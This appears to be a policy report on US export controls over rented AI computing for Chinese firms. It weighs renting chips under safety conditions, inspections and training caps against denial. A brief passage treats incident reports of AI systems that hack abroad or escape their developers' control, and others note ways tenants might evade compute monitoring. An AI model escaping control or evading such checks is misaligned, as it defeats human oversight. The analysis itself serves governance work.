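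According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers intermediaries, meaning customers from unrestricted countries that train models for, or supply them to, a Chinese company. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents chips to a start-up in Singapore, which trains a model for a company in Shanghai. If the job is large enough, the data centre's chip supplier may be breaking the law unless it has a licence.

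Cloud companies are well placed to run such checks because they already know who pays them and how many hours each customer uses. But many may turn Chinese customers away because tracing hidden ownership is difficult and mistakes could be expensive. That would reduce China's access without giving any Chinese company a way to earn it back.

One exemption lets a data centre supply unlimited computing to Chinese companies for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or content to show users. The supplier must report the arrangement to the bureau. The officials behind the rule think these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content, so a Chinese video company could use the chips to choose clips but not to run a chatbot.

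The chips must do nothing else, and attestation could help confirm this by showing which program was running. The bureau currently relies on the supplier's report.

### Contracts that were already running

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. Many contracts also don't give suppliers the right to the customer information they now need.

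The bureau says some of these arrangements may have been illegal all along. It says a 2023 export rule covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company, including those in a data centre where such a company used more than half of the computing power. It advises anyone who broke the rule to report themselves.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". BIS had previously advised that supplying computing capacity was not itself subject to export controls. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) says that the new reading casts doubt on contracts in which a Chinese company rents whole servers.

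According to WilmerHale, it is also unclear whether the bureau can impose every part of the rule without a new law. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have let it control remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

Both doubts matter for any later deal. A Chinese company that followed official guidance has learned that its contract may have been illegal, so it would have reason to distrust the next American terms. If a court decided that the bureau could not control rented computing, Washington could no longer offer licences for it in exchange for concessions.

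### Five more countries need licences

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. American officials think the risk of chips being passed on illegally is unusually high in these countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report each month who received the chips, how many, and where.

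A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. Holland & Knight list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved organisations.

Officials will review these applications case by case. According to the National Law Review (2026), they will consider American security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how much it cooperates on enforcement. A government such as Malaysia's can therefore improve its companies' access by strengthening its controls and cooperating more. However, these conditions are meant to keep chips from China and do not address AI safety.

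### Could a licence become an offer to China?

The bureau will also review, case by case, applications from data centres serving Chinese companies. It has not set a presumption of denial, so officials could approve a job at a named site, for a named customer, up to an agreed amount of computing. They could also require attestation and a safety test without a new law from Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule on chip sales, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Federal Register, 2026), is a precedent for attaching conditions. One condition was that Chinese buyers screen their remote users to keep out prohibited parties.

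The new rule also gives Washington something to trade, because Chinese companies can no longer rent large amounts of computing freely.

But the rule's stated purpose makes generous licences unlikely. The bureau says the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced AI models on American chips. It fears such models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. A licence for a large training run would defeat that purpose unless officials decided the conditions removed the danger. Any conditions would also bind only the data centre, so a licence alone would not commit the Chinese government to anything.

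The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale take this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule. Treasury's role may also make the licences easier to use in negotiations, since Treasury Secretary Bessent has led talks with Beijing on AI safety.

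The bureau's decisions on existing services should provide the first good evidence. If it approves some of them with limits on computing power and regular reports, it will have created conditional access, though not yet tied to AI safety. If it lets the deadline pass without approving any, it will have cut off access that Chinese companies were using.

American data centres remain another possible channel, and they would suit the rent-not-sell proposal well because American hosts could carry out the checks and American officials could enforce the conditions. But hosts still have reason to be cautious. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the bureau's May 2025 guidance treated training a model for a Chinese company as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence use, wherever the data centre was.

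### Secrecy, sudden cut-offs and dependence

Renting would require China to put a lot of trust in the host, because Chinese users would be putting their code, data and finished models on the host's machines. If the host is American, US courts can order it to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. Chinese law also requires official approval before companies send some sensitive data out of the country.

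Confidential computing, which Nvidia's H100 supports, would reduce the risk to secrecy. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory or blocks other programs from reading it, so the host can run the job without seeing the data. The customer releases its keys only after attestation shows the protection is on. A host served with a court order should then be able to hand over only encrypted data.

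The tenant still has to trust both the chip's maker and the host that holds the machines. China's internet regulator has already accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in its chips. In 2025, university researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors in an attack called TEE.fail. They needed physical access, which a host always has. Possession makes tampering easier, so renting gives the host an advantage that China would have if it bought the chips.

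Confidential computing also makes it harder for the host to enforce conditions on use, because a host that cannot see the work cannot judge whether a customer is training a medical model or a military one. A safety test inside the protected system would help if both governments trusted it.

China would also worry about a sudden cut-off. A contract could guarantee notice before the host ended access for political reasons, while allowing it to stop a job immediately for a proven breach. A tenant that received notice could use the remaining time to rush through a prohibited training run, so the safe length depends on how many chips it rents. At 40 percent of theoretical speed:

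longest safe notice = cap ÷ (chips × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds)

| H100s rented | Longest notice with a cap of 10²⁵ operations | Longest notice with a cap of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 293 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

With a cap of 10²⁶, the host could promise six months' notice at little risk if the tenant rented 10,000 chips, but could not safely promise even a month if it rented 100,000. This holds if the tenant starts a new run on the day it receives notice; a tenant already partway through a run could finish sooner. Smaller contracts therefore allow a more reliable promise, but they are also worth less to China.

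A neutral host could make it harder for either government to end access on its own. For example, an organisation in a third country could own the data centre and stop a job only if two of three parties agreed: the host, the United States and China. The host could also decide whether a tenant had broken the rules, so that the United States could not invent a breach to avoid giving notice.

American law limits how neutral a host country could be. Singapore and Malaysia are obvious candidates, but both now need licences for advanced chips. Even a data centre in Switzerland would need a licence to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Washington could also withhold new chips and software updates. A neutral host would therefore protect China better against a hasty American decision than against a lasting change of policy.

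None of these remedies ends China's dependence on foreign chips. China could limit the risk by renting for occasional large training runs and using Huawei's chips for everyday services. But a Chinese developer that loses access during a large run might have to repeat much of the work on slower chips.

Chinese companies accepted this dependence when few conditions applied. As restrictions reduced chip sales to China, demand rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review. This shows that Chinese companies valued rented computing, but it doesn't show that Beijing would accept tests and usage records in exchange for it. Beijing's protest at the November rule suggests that it valued the access too, though Beijing objects to most new American controls.

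### Other excluded countries

The restricted list covers Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under a US arms embargo, as well as China and Macau. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names Afghanistan, Haiti, Lebanon and Nicaragua among them. Washington drew up the list to control weapons, so it gives little indication of which countries might build dangerous AI.

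Most companies in Haiti or Lebanon will never need 758 H100s, and the rule doesn't cover smaller rentals. But a Lebanese company that wanted to rent more could face the same licence requirement as a large Chinese developer, even if its work was harmless and its government would accept inspection.

Conditional renting might work better for some of these countries than for China. They have no advanced chip industry that could replace the rented computing power, and cutting off their access would leave them with no foreign chips to misuse. Conditional renting would restrain Russia or North Korea less if they got chips or computing power from China instead.

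Some of these governments are under separate American sanctions, which a new AI licensing policy would not remove. For others, a list based on how a country regulates AI would be fairer than the present one. Lebanon could then qualify for more computing power without first persuading Washington to lift an arms embargo.

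## Who would regard such a regime as legitimate?

Political scientists call a rule-maker legitimate when those it governs believe it has the right to rule. Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries now need American licences for advanced AI chips, and none of them had a vote on the requirement. Their companies may obey because they want the chips, whether or not their governments think Washington had the right to decide.

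Whether governments believe a regime is legitimate affects how much enforcement it needs. The political scientist Ian Hurd names three reasons why states obey rules: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a sense that the rule is legitimate. A government that obeys only from fear has reason to cheat whenever it thinks it is unobserved, so others have to keep monitoring it.

Legitimacy has several sources, and an arrangement can have one without the others:

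- Governments accept rules more readily if they have a say, meaning that they helped to write the rules and can help to change them.
- They look for equal application, meaning that the same conduct gets the same treatment whoever is responsible.
- They judge results. Even an unequal arrangement may win acceptance if it prevents disasters or supplies something its members need.

### Haves and have-nots

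The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fails the test of equal application. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars its 186 other members from building any. India has long given this as a reason for staying out. In 1998, shortly after India's second round of tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". Countries inside the treaty also complain that the division looks permanent. The five promised to negotiate on disarmament, but the world still has about 12,000 warheads. That is down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, though China's arsenal is growing.

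Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reply that nearly every country joined despite its unequal terms. In 1995 the members agreed, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely. Most of them evidently preferred an unequal treaty to a world in which their neighbours might build nuclear weapons.

But resentment has made the treaty harder to enforce. Brazil called it discriminatory and did not join until 1998. It then accepted the basic rule, but its sense of unfairness gave it a reason to refuse stricter inspection. In 2004 it refused to let inspectors see all of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, citing commercial secrets, until the two sides compromised. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out new restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and it still has not signed the Additional Protocol, which would give inspectors wider access.

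China would probably be one of the haves in an AI agreement, so complaints about discrimination would come from countries such as Brazil and Indonesia.

### Four ways of making the rules

| Arrangement | A say in the rules | Equal application | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial by the United States | Washington decides | Depends on nationality | Slows China, but sets no limit on dangerous AI |
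| A club of allies that others may join | Founders write the rules and later members accept them | Possible if admission depends on conduct | Could control most of the chip supply, but not China's |
| A US–China agreement | Two governments | Equal between the two, but perhaps not for others | Could cover most of the world's AI computing power |
| A UN body | Every member state | Formally equal | Wide membership, but no power over frontier AI so far |

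American denial does worst on the first two tests. ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that the public has 60 days to comment on the November licence rule, but the rule took effect before anyone could comment. Denial has also begun to affect countries other than China. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that the US government applied export controls to two new Anthropic models in June 2026, and the company had to restrict access for foreign nationals. The Indian Express' *In China’s creation of new global AI body* cited this case in describing a growing fear that safety might become "a cloak for technology denial".

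Belfield argues that if the United States and its allies developed frontier AI together, their project could be more legitimate than one run by a large technology company or a single country. That is plausible, because more governments would have a say, but Belfield compares the joint project only with narrower ones. China and most developing countries would still have no part in it.

Supporters of a club of democracies might object that the Chinese government does not answer to voters, so letting it vote would not give Chinese citizens a say. This is a strong point about whether a regime deserves obedience, but it matters less to whether the regime would work, because the Chinese government would decide whether to admit inspectors.

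Joining a club may not bring secure access either. The US-led group Pax Silica aims to build trusted supply chains for chips and critical minerals. Singapore took part in its first summit in December 2025, but less than a year later it was on the list of countries that need licences.

An agreement between the United States and China would leave everyone else out of the drafting, so its appeal would have to rest on results. It could deliver them, since about 82 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to those two countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, rejects that approach. He said in Shanghai in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

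### China's alternatives

China has presented itself as the champion of countries without a say. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a non-binding Chinese resolution on helping developing countries to build and use AI. The United States supported it, although it called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that China can cite against export controls.

A year later, China published a 13-point plan, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes AI as a possible "international public good". The plan calls for shared computing infrastructure, common standards and safety testing, and supports a central role for the UN. It does not propose international inspection or limits on training.

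At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had been the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* noted that no major Western democracy signed in July.

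WAICO's work is mostly assistance. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that WAICO will help members exchange technology, coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine. None of these tasks would let it inspect a data centre or stop a training run. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that WAICO can influence how countries use AI without such authority. That may be true of standards and training programmes, but this influence would not help to verify compliance with a limit.

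The benefits are modest so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China shared them equally among the other 37 members, each would get:

5,000 ÷ 5 ÷ 37 ≈ 27 places a year

WAICO gives its members a seat, but China proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps its treaty documents. The organisation is too new for anyone to know whether the other members can outvote or restrain China.

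The principle of digital sovereignty, which underlies China's appeal, could also hinder verification. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) quotes a paper that China submitted to UN talks on cyber security in July 2026. In it, China asks countries to "respect each other's digital sovereignty" and affirms their right to choose their own path in technology. This principle attracts governments that dislike American conditions, but a government that took it literally could refuse every foreign inspector.

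### The UN and the American objection

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments can discuss the subject with companies and researchers. The Assembly set the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can set limits or punish anyone.

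The United States opposed even this. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

Washington has since agreed to its own AI dialogue with Beijing, so it objects to UN authority more than to diplomacy. A reasonable argument for its view is that every UN member has one vote in the Assembly, but only a few have companies that build frontier AI, so a majority could support duties that would not burden its own members. That would be a good reason not to give the Assembly power over training runs, but it applies only weakly to a panel that just gives advice. Advice from scientists chosen by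 many governments might also make a later US–China limit easier for others to accept.

### How five countries took the licence rule

The November rule is a test of how governments respond to controls they had no part in writing. It exempts American companies but not their local competitors. HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* calls this a "two-tier operating environment". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) adds that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries it covers.

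Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded by offering to help the United States check chips in the country, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it would act against companies that used the country to evade them. American officials had already checked equipment in June 2025 at Megaspeed, the company under investigation for smuggling. However, Singapore's home ministry said that American investigators had done little to help with its own inquiry.

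Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply with the American rule, although he was unsure how it would affect their financing. Malaysia had joined China's WAICO four months earlier, but membership did not stop it from following American rules. Indonesia and Brazil had also joined, but Singapore and Thailand had not, according to The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*.

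The governments of Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil seem to have said little in public about the rule. The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* quotes protests from two Chinese ministries but no Thai official. Their silence might mean that they accepted the rule or that they were negotiating in private.

None of this shows that the five think the rule is fair. They need American chips, and a public quarrel could hurt their applications, since officials will consider each country's cooperation. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale quote Greg Poling of the think tank CSIS, who expects the burden of compliance to grow until countries have to choose a side. They also point out that a company that obeyed one government could face penalties from the other, because China warned in May 2025 that companies carrying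 out American restrictions on Huawei's chips might break Chinese law.

### Small regimes that worked

Controls can work without being popular. The Missile Technology Control Regime began with seven members, and the countries they refused to supply had no vote. Brazil, which wanted rocket technology for its space programme, objected to such restrictions but joined in 1995. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also tightened its terms without asking the buyers. A small group can act faster than the UN and has fewer members who might undercut it.

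These groups mainly withheld goods, which a supplier can do without the buyer's consent. Their success therefore supports the claim that Washington can keep many chips from China even while other countries complain. It is much weaker evidence on whether a small group could verify limits inside China, because inspectors there would need Beijing's permission.

China's own conduct weakens its complaint about unilateral controls. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. China made this rule unilaterally, and like the American rules on foreign-made chips, it applied to trade between other countries. China has since suspended the rule but kept its earlier licence requirements for several rare earths.

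Beijing evidently does not object in principle to one country controlling a supply that others need. But third countries can resent both sets of controls, and China's double standard does not make the American rules fairer to Malaysia.

### The price of enforcement

A control regime can survive without much legitimacy, but it then has to rely more on surveillance and penalties. Suppose a smuggler expects to make $10 million from a shipment and has a chance *p* of being caught and losing the profit. To deter the smuggler, the penalty must be greater than:

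$10 million × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If local customs officers and police help, *p* might be 0.5, and a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough. If they do only what they must and *p* falls to 0.2, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million. These probabilities are invented, but enforcement does depend on local help. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue but used only about 1 percent of its chips, so American investigators need records from Singapore to find out where the rest went.

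A US–China agreement that other countries had to obey would be harder to enforce if those countries saw it as illegitimate. In Coe and Vaynman's account of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the superpowers could coerce the holdouts only because most countries complied voluntarily. If dozens of governments thought an AI agreement merely protected the two countries' lead in AI, Washington and Beijing would have to police many more data centres themselves. They could reduce this work by giving other countries seats on the inspecting body or a share of the computing power.

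The regime would need China's own consent, because the other parties could not make up for its absence with more policing. China could consent without considering every rule fair, as it did when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But an AI agreement would require much more of China than that treaty did, and China would be unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors under rules that only the United States could change.

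## How could denial be turned into conditional access?

US officials could already license a small rental of computing power to a Chinese company with safety conditions attached. A lasting exchange of access for restraint would also need agreed limits, checks and a response to cheating. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would both begin with the United States and its allies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would begin with the United States and China. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, an AI Frontiers commentary, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) propose a formula, rather than an agreement, that Washington could use to decide how many chips to sell.

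| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI draft | Total-compute plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US and democratic allies, then most willing states; China's place undecided | US allies, then states with certified regulation | US and China, then as many states as possible | None; Washington decides alone |
| Limit | Frontier models with dangerous abilities | Unsafe or secret frontier training | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | China's total compute relative to America's |
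| Access | Chips, and a share of AI's benefits | Imports of the best chips | Monitored chips, with sales between members presumed approved | Chips about as good as China's own, up to a quota |
| Checks | International experts, other members and national intelligence | An international AI agency | A technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors | US estimates of China's total |
| Response to a breach | Expulsion and loss of chips and software | No imports until the state complies | Sanctions, with sabotage or military force as a last resort | Sales stop if the American lead shrinks too far |

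### Plans that begin with allies

Under O'Keefe's plan, members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and using export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The benefits could include subsidised use of AI models, computing power reserved for running them, or cash.

An international body would write the safety standards, and each member would put them into its own law. O'Keefe thought this would work best if private companies built most frontier AI and governments regulated them in good faith. He acknowledged that a government might be lenient towards a national champion, or build frontier AI itself. The US and Chinese governments both have reasons to do so, which makes outside inspection more important for them than for most members.

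JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment on O'Keefe's plan, warns that excluded countries might form a rival coalition if they learned to make their own chips. It recommends including countries that could become technologically independent, even if they do not share the founders' outlook. By that test, China should be one of the first countries invited.

Belfield's plan has four phases:

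1. Six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, report chip transfers to a shared registry.
2. Suppliers record who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as location checks or limits on networking.
4. Members withhold the best chips from countries that do not meet the international agency's safety rules.

Only the last phase gives an excluded country a condition it can meet. Until then, the existing controls would become harder for China to evade. Belfield expects US allies to form the agency without China, and thinks China could join only later, if it can give verifiable assurances. He points out that this is still more than the present controls offer.

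But another of his proposals would make that later offer less attractive. He suggests that the United States and its allies build frontier AI in a joint project, which might eventually have first claim on the newest chips or even buy all of them for a time. China could then meet every condition of the Secure Chips Agreement and still have to wait for the best chips.

### A plan that begins with Washington and Beijing

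The MIRI draft gives the United States and China equal standing on an executive council that can act only if both agree. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek's V3 model took. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval. Within 120 days, each member would have to list every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s combined.

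Members could buy chips from one another fairly freely, but Washington and Beijing would both have to approve sales of chipmaking tools. The MIRI researchers feared that a country might build chip factories as a member and then leave. China could use the chips it bought to run existing models but not to train a new frontier model, so it would gain less from access than it would under a looser limit.

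The council's voting rule weakens enforcement. A surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the council's approval, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection of their own sites. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the rules, leaving the other to respond alone. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips, but it is hard to see who could make China or the United States do that.

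The MIRI researchers say governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement, so they sketch a gradual route to it. The route starts with declarations and hotlines, and binding limits come only after the two countries have tested the checks.

### Selling by total compute

Phillips-Robins and Tan assume the Trump administration wants to sell chips to China, and ask how it can do so without losing the American lead. They would allow only chips that match the best ones China makes in commercial quantities. They would also cap sales so the United States kept about eight or nine times as much computing power as China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed stopping sales whenever the ratio fell below ten to one.

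The quota would be:

chips China may buy = (American total ÷ target ratio) − Chinese total

Suppose the United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents, 72 percent of a world total of about 20 million. At a target ratio of eight to one between US and Chinese compute, China could have 1.8 million. The quota then depends on how many China already has.

| Estimate of China's total | Present ratio | Quota at eight to one |
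|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 12 to 1 | 600,000 |
| 1.6 million | 9 to 1 | 200,000 |
| 2 million (Epoch AI) | 7.2 to 1 | none |
| 2.8 million (ChinaTalk) | 5.1 to 1 | none |

The top two rows use the range of ratios that Phillips-Robins and Tan thought likely. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted chips without adjusting for their speed and found a ratio of only about three to one (14.3 million to 4.6 million). An official could justify selling hundreds of thousands of chips or none, depending on which estimate they used.

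The plan also sets no safety condition. China would not get more chips by admitting inspectors, and its quota would shrink whenever Huawei produced more. But a ratio could still cap an offer that did have safety conditions.

### An illustrative transition

Neither government has proposed the arrangement in the following example. The example assumes that both want to work towards a cap of 10²⁶ operations on any training run, and that either can stop at any stage.

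**Incident reports.** The governments begin by using their new incident channel to report any case in which one of their countries' AI systems breaks into computers abroad or escapes its developer's control. Both get early warning, but each also reveals some weaknesses in its companies' systems. Each can partly check the other's honesty by comparing the reports it receives with break-ins its own companies have noticed. If the reports prove useless, either government can stop sending them and will have given away little.

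RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also favours starting with nontechnical subjects such as incident reporting, because shared safety techniques might make Chinese AI more capable. It adds that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so American officials could learn from China's experience.

**Chip declarations.** Each government gives the other a confidential list of its civilian data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the number of chips in each. Each can then compare the other's figures with sales records and electricity use. Satellites can already find most sites of that size, so the list reveals less than a full register would. It might still expose smuggled chips, so Washington promises not to use it for prosecutions or sanctions. Either government can later stop updating its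 list, but the other will still know where the data centres are.

**A joint trial.** Each country provides 1,000 chips in an ordinary commercial data centre, Nvidia's in the United States and Huawei's in China. Engineers from both countries install the monitoring equipment together. The host then mixes permitted work with disguised training runs, and the visitors try to tell them apart. Suppose they catch all 60 disguised runs. If the equipment really caught only 95 percent of such runs, the chance of that result would be:

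0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%

The visitors could then be fairly confident that the equipment catches more than 95 percent. Both countries would gain evidence that neither could produce alone. The host would reveal the layout of one building but no secret models, and both sides would learn something about how to fool the equipment. Either country could end the trial by removing it.

**A small rental quota.** If the trial meets a standard that the governments published beforehand, Washington licenses a data centre in a third country to rent 5,000 H100s to approved Chinese companies for 180 days. China lets inspectors monitor one large working data centre, and the United States opens one of its own. Even at full theoretical speed, the rented chips could perform only:

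5,000 × 989 trillion × 15.6 million seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations

That is below the cap, although a company could continue the same training run elsewhere. Chinese developers get to use chips faster than Huawei's, and Washington can regularly see inside a major Chinese data centre. The tenants have to trust the host with their work, while Washington risks helping a harmful project. To reverse the arrangement, the host ends the rental and both countries close their sites to inspectors, but the tenants keep whatever they have already trained.

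**Larger quotas.** After each successful six-month check, the quota and the number of monitored sites double.

| Six-month period | Rented H100s | Monitored sites in each country | Operations at 40 percent of theoretical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | 1 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Second | 10,000 | 2 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Third | 20,000 | 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Fourth | 40,000 | 8 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

Each increase gives China more computing power and lets each government see more of the other's data centres. It also exposes more commercial secrets. From the third period, the tenants could exceed the cap by pooling their chips, so the host would have to check their work as well as count their hours. A failed check would return the quota to its previous level.

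Even 40,000 chips would equal only about 2 percent of China's computing power at the end of 2025. A quota that small might not persuade Beijing to open eight data centres, but a much larger one would make mistakes more dangerous.

### When access adds to the danger

Rented chips could help China's armed forces even if every job on them was harmless. A company that moved its chatbot to rented chips would free up chips at home, which the government could use for military work. Inspectors at the eight sites would not see how those chips were used. Washington could limit this by keeping the quota small, or by asking for checks on more of China's chips before raising it.

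Help with safety can cause a similar problem. RAND's example is a test of a model's skill at cyberattack, which a developer could also use to train that skill. In a rented data centre, the host could keep the test questions secret and tell the tenant only whether its model had passed. The host would also have to limit attempts so that the tenant could not learn the answers by trial and error.

### Promises that outlast a president or a Congress

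American promises about chips have not lasted long. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the Biden administration's three-tier rule was partly meant to provide leverage for deals with other countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule within days of their article, and later reversed its own restriction on the H20. Feith, who wants strict controls, complained that policy on advanced chips had become less clear.

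Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing expects Washington to restrict chips again at any time, so it will keep subsidising its own industry even when the controls loosen. If so, a promise of access would not stop China from preparing to do without it.

China would rely less on American promises if each exchange were short. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that Washington reverses its policy, a promise has about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of lasting four years, but about an 89 percent chance of lasting six months. China would therefore have more reason to open a data centre in return for computing power delivered within six months than for a larger amount delivered over four years.

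The legal form of the promise matters too. A president can withdraw licences that a predecessor granted. A law would be harder to undo, because Congress would normally have to pass another. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a president might still leave it, as Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019. The deal would also need a secure legal basis. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* reports that some commentators consider the 25 percent charge on H200 sales illegal. A bargain that relied on a similar charge might therefore fail in court.

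Each country could also make its promise more believable by giving the other a way to retaliate. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes how China's licensing of rare earths and other minerals has turned export controls into a contest where both sides have leverage. An agreement could let China suspend mineral licences if Washington cut off computing power without a proven breach. Washington would then have more to lose by breaking its promise, but a dispute about AI could also disrupt factories that need the minerals.

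Beijing would also have to make believable promises. It treated missile contracts signed before its November 2000 promise as exempt, so an AI agreement should state which existing projects it covers.

### Suspending access without abusing the power

If a false alarm could cut off access, honest tenants would have little security. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly finding a breach. The chance of at least one false finding in a year is:

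1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If a second, independent inspection had to confirm the breach, the chance would fall to about 0.2 percent.

Automatic suspension would work best for breaches that are easy to establish, such as a missed declaration or a refusal to let inspectors in. It could block new rentals while allowing existing jobs to finish, unless a job was itself the breach. A panel of one American, one Chinese and one third-country member would then have 30 days to decide by majority vote.

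The agreement would also have to specify what happens if the panel misses its deadline. If access resumed, a guilty government would have a reason to stall, but if the suspension continued, Washington could cut China off indefinitely by stalling.

The United States might also want to suspend China's access over Taiwan or a trade dispute. The agreement could forbid suspension on those grounds, but the United States could still cut off access under its ordinary export laws. The agreement would therefore have to treat such a cutoff as an American breach and release China from its duty to admit inspectors.

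### If China no longer wants American chips

A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said China did not plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for another two years, and might not make a much better one for a decade. Chinese companies would probably want American chips throughout that time. But Beijing has already turned away chips that its companies wanted, so an offer might not interest the government.

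The quality limit in Phillips-Robins and Tan's plan would make this problem worse. If Washington sold only chips that matched Huawei's, China would get more chips but no better technology. That might suit a policy meant to win customers for Nvidia, but a negotiator who wanted inspections in return would need to offer better chips, at least for rent.

If Beijing lost interest in American chips, the incident reports, declarations and joint trial could still go ahead, because none of them involves supplying chips. Beijing would need another reward for accepting further inspections, such as matching limits on American training runs.

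### Should access wait until verification works?

Supporters of denial could accept the early stages of this transition and still object to renting China any chips, because the computing power would help China immediately, while the methods for checking its use are unfinished. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that engineers need two to five years to develop strong security features for chips. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* argues that China already has the motive to close the gap in computing power, and that selling it chips or chipmaking tools provides the means. On this view, the United States should perfect the checks with its allies and hold back its offer to China for now.

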